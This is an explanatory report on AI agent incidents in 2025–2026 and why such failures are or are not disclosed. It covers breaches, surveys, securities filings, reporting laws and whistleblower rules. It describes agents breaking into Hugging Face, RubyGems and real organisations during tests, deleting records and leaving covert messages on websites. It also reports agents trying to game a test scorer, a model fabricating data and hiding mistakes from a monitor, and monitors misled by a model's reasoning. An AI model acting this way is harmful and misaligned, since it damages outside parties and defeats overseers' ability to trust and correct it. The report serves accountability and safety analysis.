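| Around 26 May | Agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
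| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's responders, though their leaders did not grasp what the agents' messages meant |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion |
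| 16 July | Hugging Face published its notice | The public, but without the name of the developer |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI published a statement | The public |

OpenAI says the intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July, while Lemieux and Abouzeid say 10 to 12 July.

The public therefore first learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, and then learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible. Similarly, a Cursor customer had made that company's failure public and its co-founder had disclosed what was responsible, but unlike the customer, Hugging Face already knew that it was dealing with an AI.

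The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might eventually have used that address to identify OpenAI without help.

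#### What the first statements left out

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true only in a narrow sense. The alert that started the investigation came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face's notice. The alert concerned agent activity on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI later said this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

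The July statement also left out the signs from May, June and early July, so anyone who read only that statement would have thought the trouble began with the intrusion. OpenAI included those signs in the technical report and conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face admitted in its later forensic report that its security system had detected the attack but had not given the alert enough priority to call out the team on duty. In its first notice, the company had only hinted at this by promising that serious alerts would now reach someone within minutes on "any day of the week".

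Part of the notice also served the interests of Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable AI models. The company reported that commercial AI services had refused to help analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, and that a freely downloadable model had done the analysis instead. But OpenAI soon confirmed the break-in.

The notice probably did more to make the case public than to solve it. OpenAI's alert of 19 July was unrelated to the notice and would probably have led investigators to the credentials anyway. OpenAI would then have had to warn Hugging Face, and the two could have dealt with the matter privately. But by then Hugging Face had told its users and gone to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was not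 known whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, although its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

#### Who could check OpenAI's account

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more detail than the first two statements gave, and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about it at a round table the day before. Hugging Face then published a technical timeline, which ran to 23 pages when printed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared it with OpenAI's short update of 28 July.

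In that update, OpenAI disclosed for the first time that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, as well as a few more accounts during other tests. It did not name the services. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) carried a comment from Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud computing company Modal. He said that one of Modal's customers had left a system open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was unharmed. Hugging Face, the victim, had mentioned an unnamed outside provider in its timeline, which gave reporters something to ask about.

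OpenAI also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, review how its agents had behaved. METR (2026) took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period to be reviewed, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own investigation from the review. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, but not the general terms of the review.

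Those terms let the reviewers establish what the agents did. They counted roughly 1,200 agents using the shared message board and about 700 joining the attack, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. But they could not examine why the warning in late May had no effect, because it came a month before the period they reviewed. The public has only OpenAI's account of that warning, and there could be other early signs that the company did not mention.

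The investigators also disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. METR found that they most often joined in because they were curious about how the test was scored and hoped to trick the scorer. According to OpenAI's analysis, most of them already had the right answer but wrote in their reasoning that they also had to show they had found it in the intended way. All three investigators had far better records than anyone had of Replit's agent, and they agree on who attacked Hugging Face, but their conclusions about motives still rest largely on text that the agents wrote.

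### The matplotlib maintainer, February 2026

The only deployed agent in Lemieux and Abouzeid's study harmed an individual, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library that programmers use to draw charts. After Shambaugh closed a change that an agent running on OpenClaw had proposed, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh described the incident on 12 February 2026 in a post called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote about it the same day.

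Shambaugh had no agreement with whoever ran the agent, and needed no inside information because the hostile post was on the open web. Shambaugh explained that an AI agent had written it in response to a rejected piece of code. Without that explanation, a reader might have taken the post for an ordinary quarrel between programmers.

Exposing a hostile post also sends people to read it, however, so a maintainer who cared more about being left alone might reasonably have ignored the post.

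Shambaugh could prove that the post existed, but not who decided to write it. An anonymous operator later came forward, but Lemieux and Abouzeid still report low confidence that an autonomous agent was responsible. A person who runs an agent can tell it to write an attack, or write one and blame the agent. The operator's instructions and the agent's log would show what happened, but the operator, whom outsiders can't identify, holds both.

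### Anthropic's report on its own tests

Nobody outside Anthropic had complained about the incidents it disclosed on 30 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted the company to look for them. Staff began to review old test records on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs.

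In each incident, Anthropic had asked its model, Claude, to break into a fictional company's system to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests. Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

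Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed the activity, although both presumably had some record of it on their servers. If Anthropic had said nothing, these incidents would very likely have stayed private.

Several things may have led Anthropic to disclose its incidents. OpenAI's announcement had made such a disclosure less unusual and had given every other developer a reason to expect questions. Anthropic had also warned the three organisations, any of which could then have gone public. The report doesn't mention a legal duty, under California's reporting law or any other. It does list differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favour Anthropic, and this comparison needs more checking than the admission itself.

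#### What changed by September

On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the first report in several ways.

Anthropic added a fourth break-in, which an early Claude Opus 4.6 model had carried out in January 2026. The company had used an AI agent to search the test records in July, but the search missed a set of them. Staff came across the missing records in August while collecting material for an outside review that METR had not yet begun.

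The assessment also described one of the original incidents more fully. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September account, Claude downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletion is a serious omission from the July account, although Anthropic may not have known about it after a week's work.

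Most importantly, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than Claude. Anthropic had relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly stated that the systems were simulated. The company now wrote that it should not have drawn strong conclusions "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Many people who read the Replit agent's apology had made the same mistake.

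Anthropic later tried a better method. It restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, at various points in that incident and altered the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did next, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

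After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but an AI reviewer can be misled. The same assessment describes a monitoring tool that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the tool accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic used a different tool for the search, but both relied on one model to interpret what another had done.

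METR can check this case better than it could check OpenAI's. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it eight weeks, which can be extended, and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees can also share confidential information with it. Anthropic had even less control over the disclosure of a separate set of failures, because UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, itself reported that agents had overstepped in 10 of its 122 test runs.

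### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, five days before Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests, another of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled in the form there and indicated that it might have information about one of the cases.

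The police had the tip from the start, but it was marked as spam, and they had no particular reason to suspect an AI company. They learned the truth when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. The delay, from 18 July to 7 October, was 81 days, which is closer to three months than the two usually given.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that these "cases involve real victims, grieving families". They objected both to how long Anthropic took to find the tip and to how long it took to report it. These are different faults, because a company that doesn't know what its agents have sent needs better monitoring, whereas one that knows and delays reporting it has chosen to wait.

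The police probably disclosed the tip first. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) describes Anthropic as planning to publish a report, which suggests the police statement came out before Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The gap may have been only a few hours, but the police decided for themselves when to speak and how to describe what had happened.

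Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved. Anthropic said that naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. It listed four kinds of behaviour, including Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", without indicating that such a form might concern an unsolved murder.

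The other kinds mostly involved Claude getting around restrictions on websites or on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. That may well be true of the false tip, at least in terms of police time, since nobody seems to have investigated it. But the police objected to the delay and to any use of a murder case, and Anthropic could not decide for them how much that should matter.

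Anthropic presented the October report as part of a plan, announced a month earlier, to publish more often about how its models behave, so the report had no single trigger like OpenAI's statement in July. But Anthropic had already briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, and it could not expect all of them to keep quiet. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the disclosures to a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

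For now, outsiders can check very little of the October report. The agencies can confirm what reached their own websites, but only Anthropic can search for further cases. The Philadelphia case is the exception, because the affected party has also spoken about it.

### Records that the developer did not control

Anthropic chose what to search and when to publish. OpenAI had less control over what became public in September, when outside researchers began finding traces of its agents on other people's websites.

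Early that month, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to swap answers during a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then searched for more sites and kept finding them. Two days after an earlier article on the wiki, Fortune (2026) reported traces on 12 more websites, some from before the period the original researchers had covered and some from after it.

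The owners of these sites were also affected outsiders, but they did not raise the alarm. Satter and Seetharaman list a chemistry wiki a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal sites of two Polish technology workers and a two-decade-old hobby site about text-editing software. None of the owners replied to Reuters, and some may have forgotten they still had a website. The evidence came out anyway because anyone could read what the agents had written on the pages.

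OpenAI disputed that this was hacking. According to The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*, the company had acknowledged by 5 September that its agents had written to several websites. It said it had treated the episode as misalignment in research, meaning unwanted behaviour by a model, rather than as a conventional security incident. OpenAI had no settled procedure at the time for telling the public about misalignment, so whether outsiders heard of an episode could depend on how its staff classified it. The company promised a procedure and published it on 16 September.

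A few days after the wiki report, three of its four authors published another report, on an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a public store of software for the Ruby programming language. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. In late July, OpenAI had written that its review had so far found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion. That could be true, because the RubyGems attack may have been smaller or OpenAI may not have found it yet, but it would have been wrong to conclude that there was little left to find.

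Transluce, an independent research laboratory, searched further back in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that visits web addresses for its users and publishes what it finds. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary, on three occasions between 25 May and 21 June, agents with ordinary research tasks failed to get the data they were looking for and began testing the provider's website for weaknesses. The providers were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts succeeded.

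Transluce found the same pattern as early as 6 March, two months before the first event in OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May. Anthropic's incident happened earlier, in January, but outsiders know about it only because Anthropic told them. Transluce did not depend on the developer's disclosure because the records it used belonged to another company. OpenAI could not edit them or choose which months to include.

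Attribution is weaker when investigators work from outside. Transluce connected two of the three later attempts to OpenAI's agents because they shared targets, methods and timing with activity already linked to the company. This evidence is reasonable, but a person with a script could produce some of the same patterns, and the attribution for March is less certain. Transluce also asked whether the agents had learned the habit over successive rounds of training, and concluded that the evidence is "consistent with, but does not prove" that idea. OpenAI's logs from March could settle both who was responsible and whether training taught the agents the habit.

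This method works only when an agent uses a public service that keeps records. Most routine business agents, such as the dental practice's, have no reason to use one.

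## Why other failures stay private

The failures described so far became public under conditions that most businesses never meet. The table below compares eleven cases and gives the delay between each failure and the first public statement about it. The last column is a judgement about which single condition, if absent, would most likely have kept the case, or the AI's part in it, private.

| Case | First discloser | Delay | Evidence held | Condition that mattered most (judgement) |
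|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Jason Lemkin, the owner | About a day or less | Screenshots of the chat | Lemkin needed nobody's permission |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Jer Crane, the owner | Ten minutes, by his account | The deletion command and the agent's explanation | The data was still missing when he posted |
| 48,000 files, 2026 | The developer who lost them | Not established | The agent's log and message | The developer chose to post on a busy forum |
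| Cursor, 2025 | A customer, then a co-founder for the AI's role | Probably days | The support email | The co-founder admitted that a bot wrote it |
| Air Canada, 2024 | The tribunal | 460 days | A screenshot and the airline's admission | The tribunal published its reasons |
| New York's MyCity chatbot, 2024 | The Markup and its partners | About five months from launch | Answers to test questions | Anyone could use the chatbot |
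| Amazon's Kiro, 2026 | Employees, through the *Financial Times* | About two months | Their accounts of the outage | Several employees would talk |
| Meta's internal agent, 2026 | Insiders, through The Information | About a week | Internal messages and an incident report | A reporter saw the records |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI for the agents' origin | Three or four days after the break-in ended | A log of more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face told its users |
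| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest of the first three | Test records | Anthropic searched its old records |
| Philadelphia murder tip, 2026 | Probably the police | Nearly 12 weeks | The form and Anthropic's notice | Anthropic told the police |

Some of these judgements are close. Moffatt's screenshot, for instance, mattered almost as much as the tribunal's practice of publishing its reasons.

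The owners disclosed their failures quickly, while most of the cases that depended on a ruling, a leak or a search of old records took weeks or months to become public. Even those delays are probably shorter than usual, since the table can't include a failure from last year that nobody has disclosed yet.

### Failures that nobody recognises

An agent's mistake is easy to miss when its report of the work looks normal. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model failed to find some county earnings data. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, it then made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. The values were plausible, so anyone who read only the answer would have had little reason to check them. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote instructions to conceal mistakes in the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI's monitor, which checked 20% of the samples,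 caught this six weeks later.

Many operators probably check less than that. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), from the professional association ISACA, reports answers from more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security and related fields. Only 36% said that people at their organisation approve most AI-generated actions in advance, and 11% said that people step in only when something alerts them. Another 20% did not know how anyone oversaw the AI's decisions, even though many of the respondents check systems for a living. The poll did not measure failures, so it can't show how many mistakes were missed.

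Companies can also underestimate a failure they have already found. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's first automated scan detected only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that its investigators later recovered.

Someone who does notice the damage may blame a colleague or a software bug, especially if nobody knew an agent was running. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 82% of respondents said their organisation had discovered unknown AI agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing such agents, commissioned the survey, so the true share may well be lower. People can also blame the wrong cause when everybody knows about the AI tools. In ISACA's poll, only 18% said their organisation required staff to disclose substantial AI help with their work and enforced the rule, while 32% said it had no such requirement.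 Without disclosure, a manager who finds an invented figure in a report will naturally blame the person who signed it.

Few public records describe mistakes by people who acted on an AI's output. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, only 36 are of this kind, while 380 involve an agent that acted by itself. Their registry focuses on agents, which explains much of the gap. Still, employees often follow an AI's advice, and when the advice is bad, the result looks like the employee's own error.

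Even an AI developer can be unsure whether an agent caused a failure. At Anthropic, an employee's agent started several sub-agents, whose old instructions let them bypass permission checks. One of them deleted other jobs, probably by accident, but Lemieux and Abouzeid have only medium confidence that an autonomous agent was responsible. At an ordinary company, an engineer who found those jobs missing might simply have restarted them.

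Missing logs rarely stop a customer from complaining. The Cursor customer, for example, needed only an email. Logs matter more inside the company, where without them an employee can't prove what happened and a manager has no explanation to publish. In ISACA's poll, 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators. Even full records don't guarantee an explanation. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. The company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked useful, "may have played a part" in combination. Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. Without such a rule, a dental practice has no particular reason to keep the log of a lost appointment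 after the patient has rebooked.

People have much less reason to publicize an agent's failure when they can restore the lost data from a backup. Lemkin and Crane both posted before they had their data back. If Railway's interface had shown Crane the surviving backup, he could probably have restored the volume that afternoon, and his customers might have experienced only a short outage.

The Agent Incident Registry has 92 records of agents failing without any attacker involved, and in 87 of them a real party suffered a consequence. Agents surely make more harmless mistakes than that ratio implies. Some of the imbalance may come from how the records were classified, because even a temporary loss can count as a consequence, but the likelier explanation is that people seldom write publicly about a mistake they have already undone.

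### Reasons to keep quiet

Employment contracts usually forbid staff to discuss internal matters, and supplier contracts often place the same restriction on the firms that install and maintain agents. A settlement can add another confidentiality agreement. No supplier in the eleven cases above was the first to disclose a client's failure, and the employees who disclosed the Amazon and Meta incidents did so anonymously. This suggests that suppliers and employees seldom speak openly, but it is weak evidence that contracts are the reason, because suppliers also want to keep their clients and employees want to keep their jobs.

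A supplier can see a pattern of failures that none of its clients can see. If one company maintains the booking agent for a thousand dental practices, its support staff may know that the agent loses appointments every week, while each practice knows only about its own patients.

For the company itself, disclosing a failure can mean lost customers, lawsuits and a lower share price. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. If so, a general warning beforehand protects a company from some of the damage, which gives it a good reason to tell investors that its AI might fail. It has much less reason to disclose an actual failure.

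A firm that explains exactly how its agent deleted a client's records also helps its competitors, who can avoid the same mistake and whose salespeople can quote the explanation to the firm's customers. Everybody would be safer if all firms published such accounts, but each firm does better if only the others do. Publicity sometimes helps the company that speaks, as when Hugging Face used its notice to argue for freely downloadable models. The benefit is less clear for a parcel company whose chatbot sent customers to the wrong depot.

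### What companies say in surveys

Surveys of companies from 2025 and 2026 give little indication of how many incidents stay private, because they mostly ask whether an incident happened, not whether the company told anyone outside. Their results also vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 8% of organisations in a survey it ran with the consultancy McKinsey had experienced an AI incident. Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* puts the figure at 95% over two years. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) is the source for the first survey's sample, and The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* is the source for the sample in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company, asked about both AI breaches and keeping them quiet.

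| Survey | Sponsor's interest | Sample | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | McKinsey advises companies on AI | About 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | AI incidents, as the OECD defines them | 8% yes, 87% no, 5% did not know |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security sells tools for managing agents | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | AI agent-related incidents in the past year | 65% had at least one |
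| HiddenLayer | It sells AI security products | 250 IT and security leaders | AI security breaches in the past 12 months | 31% did not know whether they had one |

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. The OECD's definition requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Infosys included breaches of regulations, privacy violations and security breaches. A company whose chatbot misquoted a refund policy could truthfully answer no to the first survey, and might answer yes to a broader question about "incidents".

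The results also depend on who answers. McKinsey surveyed people with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, who may never hear about a small failure in another department. Security staff hear about more such failures, but they may also be keener to report a problem that would justify a larger budget, and the sponsors of the two security surveys sell remedies for these problems. Infosys, an IT services company, has a similar interest. The 8% is the least suspect of these figures, but it is closer to a measure of recognised and fairly serious incidents than of everything that went wrong.

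The figure was also 8% in the previous year's survey. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, although this is based on only about 40 organisations.

Of these surveys, only HiddenLayer's gives a figure for withholding. It found that 53% of respondents had withheld breach reporting because they feared a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure of breaches. The 53% figure should be discounted, and not only because of the sponsor's interest. HiddenLayer's announcement does not specify whether respondents kept the breach from customers, a regulator or their own managers. The survey also concerns security breaches, so it might not count an agent that deleted the wrong folder without any attacker involved. It does support the modest conclusion that fear of a backlash keeps some security leaders from reporting breaches.

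There is better evidence on how often businesses tell outsiders about ordinary cyberattacks. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, 81% of businesses informed their directors or trustees after a breach, but only 40% reported their most disruptive one externally. An external report can be a call to the bank or the police, so presumably even fewer told the public.

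These are official statistics from a publisher with no product to sell, but they don't cover AI failures. A business that has been attacked can call itself a victim and may want help from the police. Neither reason to report applies when a business's own agent sends customers the wrong prices, so 40% is probably too high for agent failures. According to the survey, its figures include only breaches that organisations could identify and were willing to report, a limit that applies to every survey in the table.

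### What companies tell investors

Company filings avoid one weakness of surveys because companies are legally liable for what they write in their filings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared those descriptions with known AI incidents.

Researchers gathered 9,001 incidents, dating from January 2016 to September 2026, from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had made or used the AI systems involved. They excluded 6,771 incidents that involved no company registered with the SEC and another 329 that lacked a suitable filing from before or after the event, which left 1,901.

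The researchers sorted both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information. AI models did most of the sorting and people checked samples of it. For each incident, the researchers looked for its risk type in the filings in force beforehand and again in the next filing:

| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
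|---|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

So for half the incidents, the company "never disclosed" a risk of that type, meaning that its filings just before and after the incident didn't mention one. For the other half, the filings did mention one, but a very general sentence was enough to count. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted for an incident in which its Bing chatbot gave false answers. When the researchers counted any warning about any AI harm as a match, about a quarter of the incidents still had none.

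Companies have become much better at warning about system failures, which include errors, false information and security weaknesses. Most of the cases in the first table are closest to this category. The share of these incidents with no matching risk fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For harms to society, such as disinformation, the share was 98% over the whole period.

A company's filings had already covered the type of risk in 58% of incidents where it had supplied the AI system, but in 24% where it had used somebody else's. Most businesses that run agents use somebody else's system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that such companies may rely on general warnings about defective products.

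#### What "reported" means

In this study, an incident counted as reported only if the company described that particular event in one of its own SEC filings. Companies did so in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. A warning that AI can make mistakes did not count, nor did a blog post, a statement to a newspaper or an apology on X. Even if Replit had been registered with the SEC, Masad's public admission would not have counted.

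In April 2026, hackers began getting Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts. Meta had already mentioned prompt injection, an attack that uses crafted text to make an AI follow someone else's instructions, in its annual filing in January, so the study classed this type of risk as disclosed. In its next quarterly filing, Meta said more about AI agents but did not acknowledge that the risk had become real.

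Every incident in the study came from a public database, so the 1.7% measures how often companies describe in a filing an event that outsiders already know about. It does not mean that companies conceal 98% of their AI failures. Many of the incidents were also too small to matter to investors. In the paper's example, a misleading picture in Google's search results may be trivial next to Alphabet's revenue.

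The sample could include only publicised failures, so if a company had kept an agent's mistake secret, the researchers had nothing to match with its filings. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study is good evidence that securities filings are a poor place to look for AI failures, but it doesn't estimate how many remain hidden.

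### Whether reporting laws would have helped

Lemkin, the Cursor customer and Moffatt had no legal duty to report anything, and Hugging Face's notice went further than any of the AI laws below would have required. This table helps show what would have happened if each of them had kept quiet and today's laws, including those about to take effect, had applied. The first four rows are the AI-specific duties that Mengesha and colleagues describe. The last two are older kinds of rule that can also cover an agent's mistake.

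| Rule | Who must report | To whom | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and operators | National authorities | Nothing automatically |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | The EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised summaries, yearly from 2027 |
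| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of large developers | The state | No individual report, unless officials release it |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Whatever those people pass on |
| US securities rules | Companies registered with the SEC | Investors, in a public filing | The filing, if the event is important enough |

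The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A "serious incident" must involve something like a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues write that reports of these incidents will go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine them.

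California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They think nearly every incident they studied falls outside the law, but they leave the final answer to lawyers. New York's law is similar in scope. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else.

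#### Replit

None of the AI laws would have required anyone to report the deletion of Lemkin's database. A coding agent working on a list of business contacts is not a high-risk use, and the loss was not catastrophic.

Data protection law comes closer to requiring disclosure, because the GDPR counts the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach even if no outsider sees it. If the list included people in Europe and the law applied to SaaStr, the company would have had 72 hours to notify an authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Since the data was recovered in about a day, SaaStr could reasonably have decided that an internal record was enough. American state laws mostly concern data that an unauthorised person has obtained, so a deletion would not normally trigger them. Replit and SaaStr were private companies, so they had no public shareholders to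 warn through the SEC.

#### Cursor and Air Canada

A false answer to a customer falls outside all six rules. Sam, the Cursor bot, did not expose personal data or endanger anyone's life. Air Canada's chatbot cost Moffatt several hundred dollars, too little to matter to an airline's investors. Consumer law may forbid companies to mislead their customers, but it does not usually require them to report each time they do.

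The EU AI Act also requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. In Cursor's case, a label on Sam's email might have led customers to suspect that the answer was invented before Truell explained. A customer would still have had to post the email for the failure to become public.

#### Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is the failure most likely to have triggered a legal duty to report. OpenAI makes general-purpose models powerful enough to fall under EU rules that require developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. It is uncertain whether the break-in qualified, because the main model involved was an internal one under test and the damage may not have been serious enough. Any report would have gone to the AI Office and could have remained private. OpenAI could probably have argued that California's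 law did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the behaviour occurred in a test.

Data breach rules apply to the organisation whose data was exposed. If the intruder had reached personal data, Hugging Face might have had to notify an authority and perhaps its users. OpenAI, whose agents broke in, would have had no equivalent duty towards Hugging Face's users. Those notified would have learned that an unknown party had broken in, which is roughly what the public learned on 16 July. Both companies were private, so the SEC's rules did not apply.

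#### Listed companies

The SEC requires public companies, including Amazon and Meta, to publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A 13-hour outage of a tool for tracking cloud spending would hardly qualify at a company of Amazon's size. Meta's incident exposed user data to Meta employees, so European data protection law may have applied, but authorities do not normally publish the notices they receive.

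American securities law also makes silence safer than an incomplete statement in one respect. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if the company should have disclosed the information, although the SEC can still act. But a company that writes that something "could" happen when it already has may be misleading investors. The SEC settled cases of this kind with Facebook, Pearson and the former Yahoo. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer to leave a minor agent failure out of a filing.

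### Protection for employees who speak

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to an authority or to someone inside the company. They give much weaker protection to people who go to reporters, as the insiders who made the Amazon and Meta failures public did.

SB 53 protects employees of the most advanced AI developers whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. These protections would not help an engineer who knows that a support bot has been inventing refund rules.

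The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper. The court covers Washington State, where Amazon has its headquarters, so the engineers who described the Kiro outage to the *Financial Times* could not have counted on the Act, even if they had thought Amazon was misleading its investors.

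The EU's whistleblower directive is more generous and now covers breaches of the AI Act. It can protect someone who goes public after an internal or official report has led to no proper action, or when the danger to the public is imminent. It generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. But to be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that someone has broken the EU laws it covers, and an agent can do a lot of damage without its operator breaking any of them.

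The building supplier with eight employees would not have to set up such a channel. Its bookkeeper, who noticed the agent paying invoices twice, probably saw an expensive mistake rather than an offence. If the bookkeeper described it online and the owner objected, these laws would offer little protection.

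## Estimating how many failures never came out

If the building supplier's bookkeeper says nothing, the double payments will never appear in a newspaper or a database, so nobody can count such failures directly. We can still get a rough idea of how many there are, either by working backwards from the public cases or by starting from records complete enough to show both successful and failed tasks.

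### Multiplying the stages

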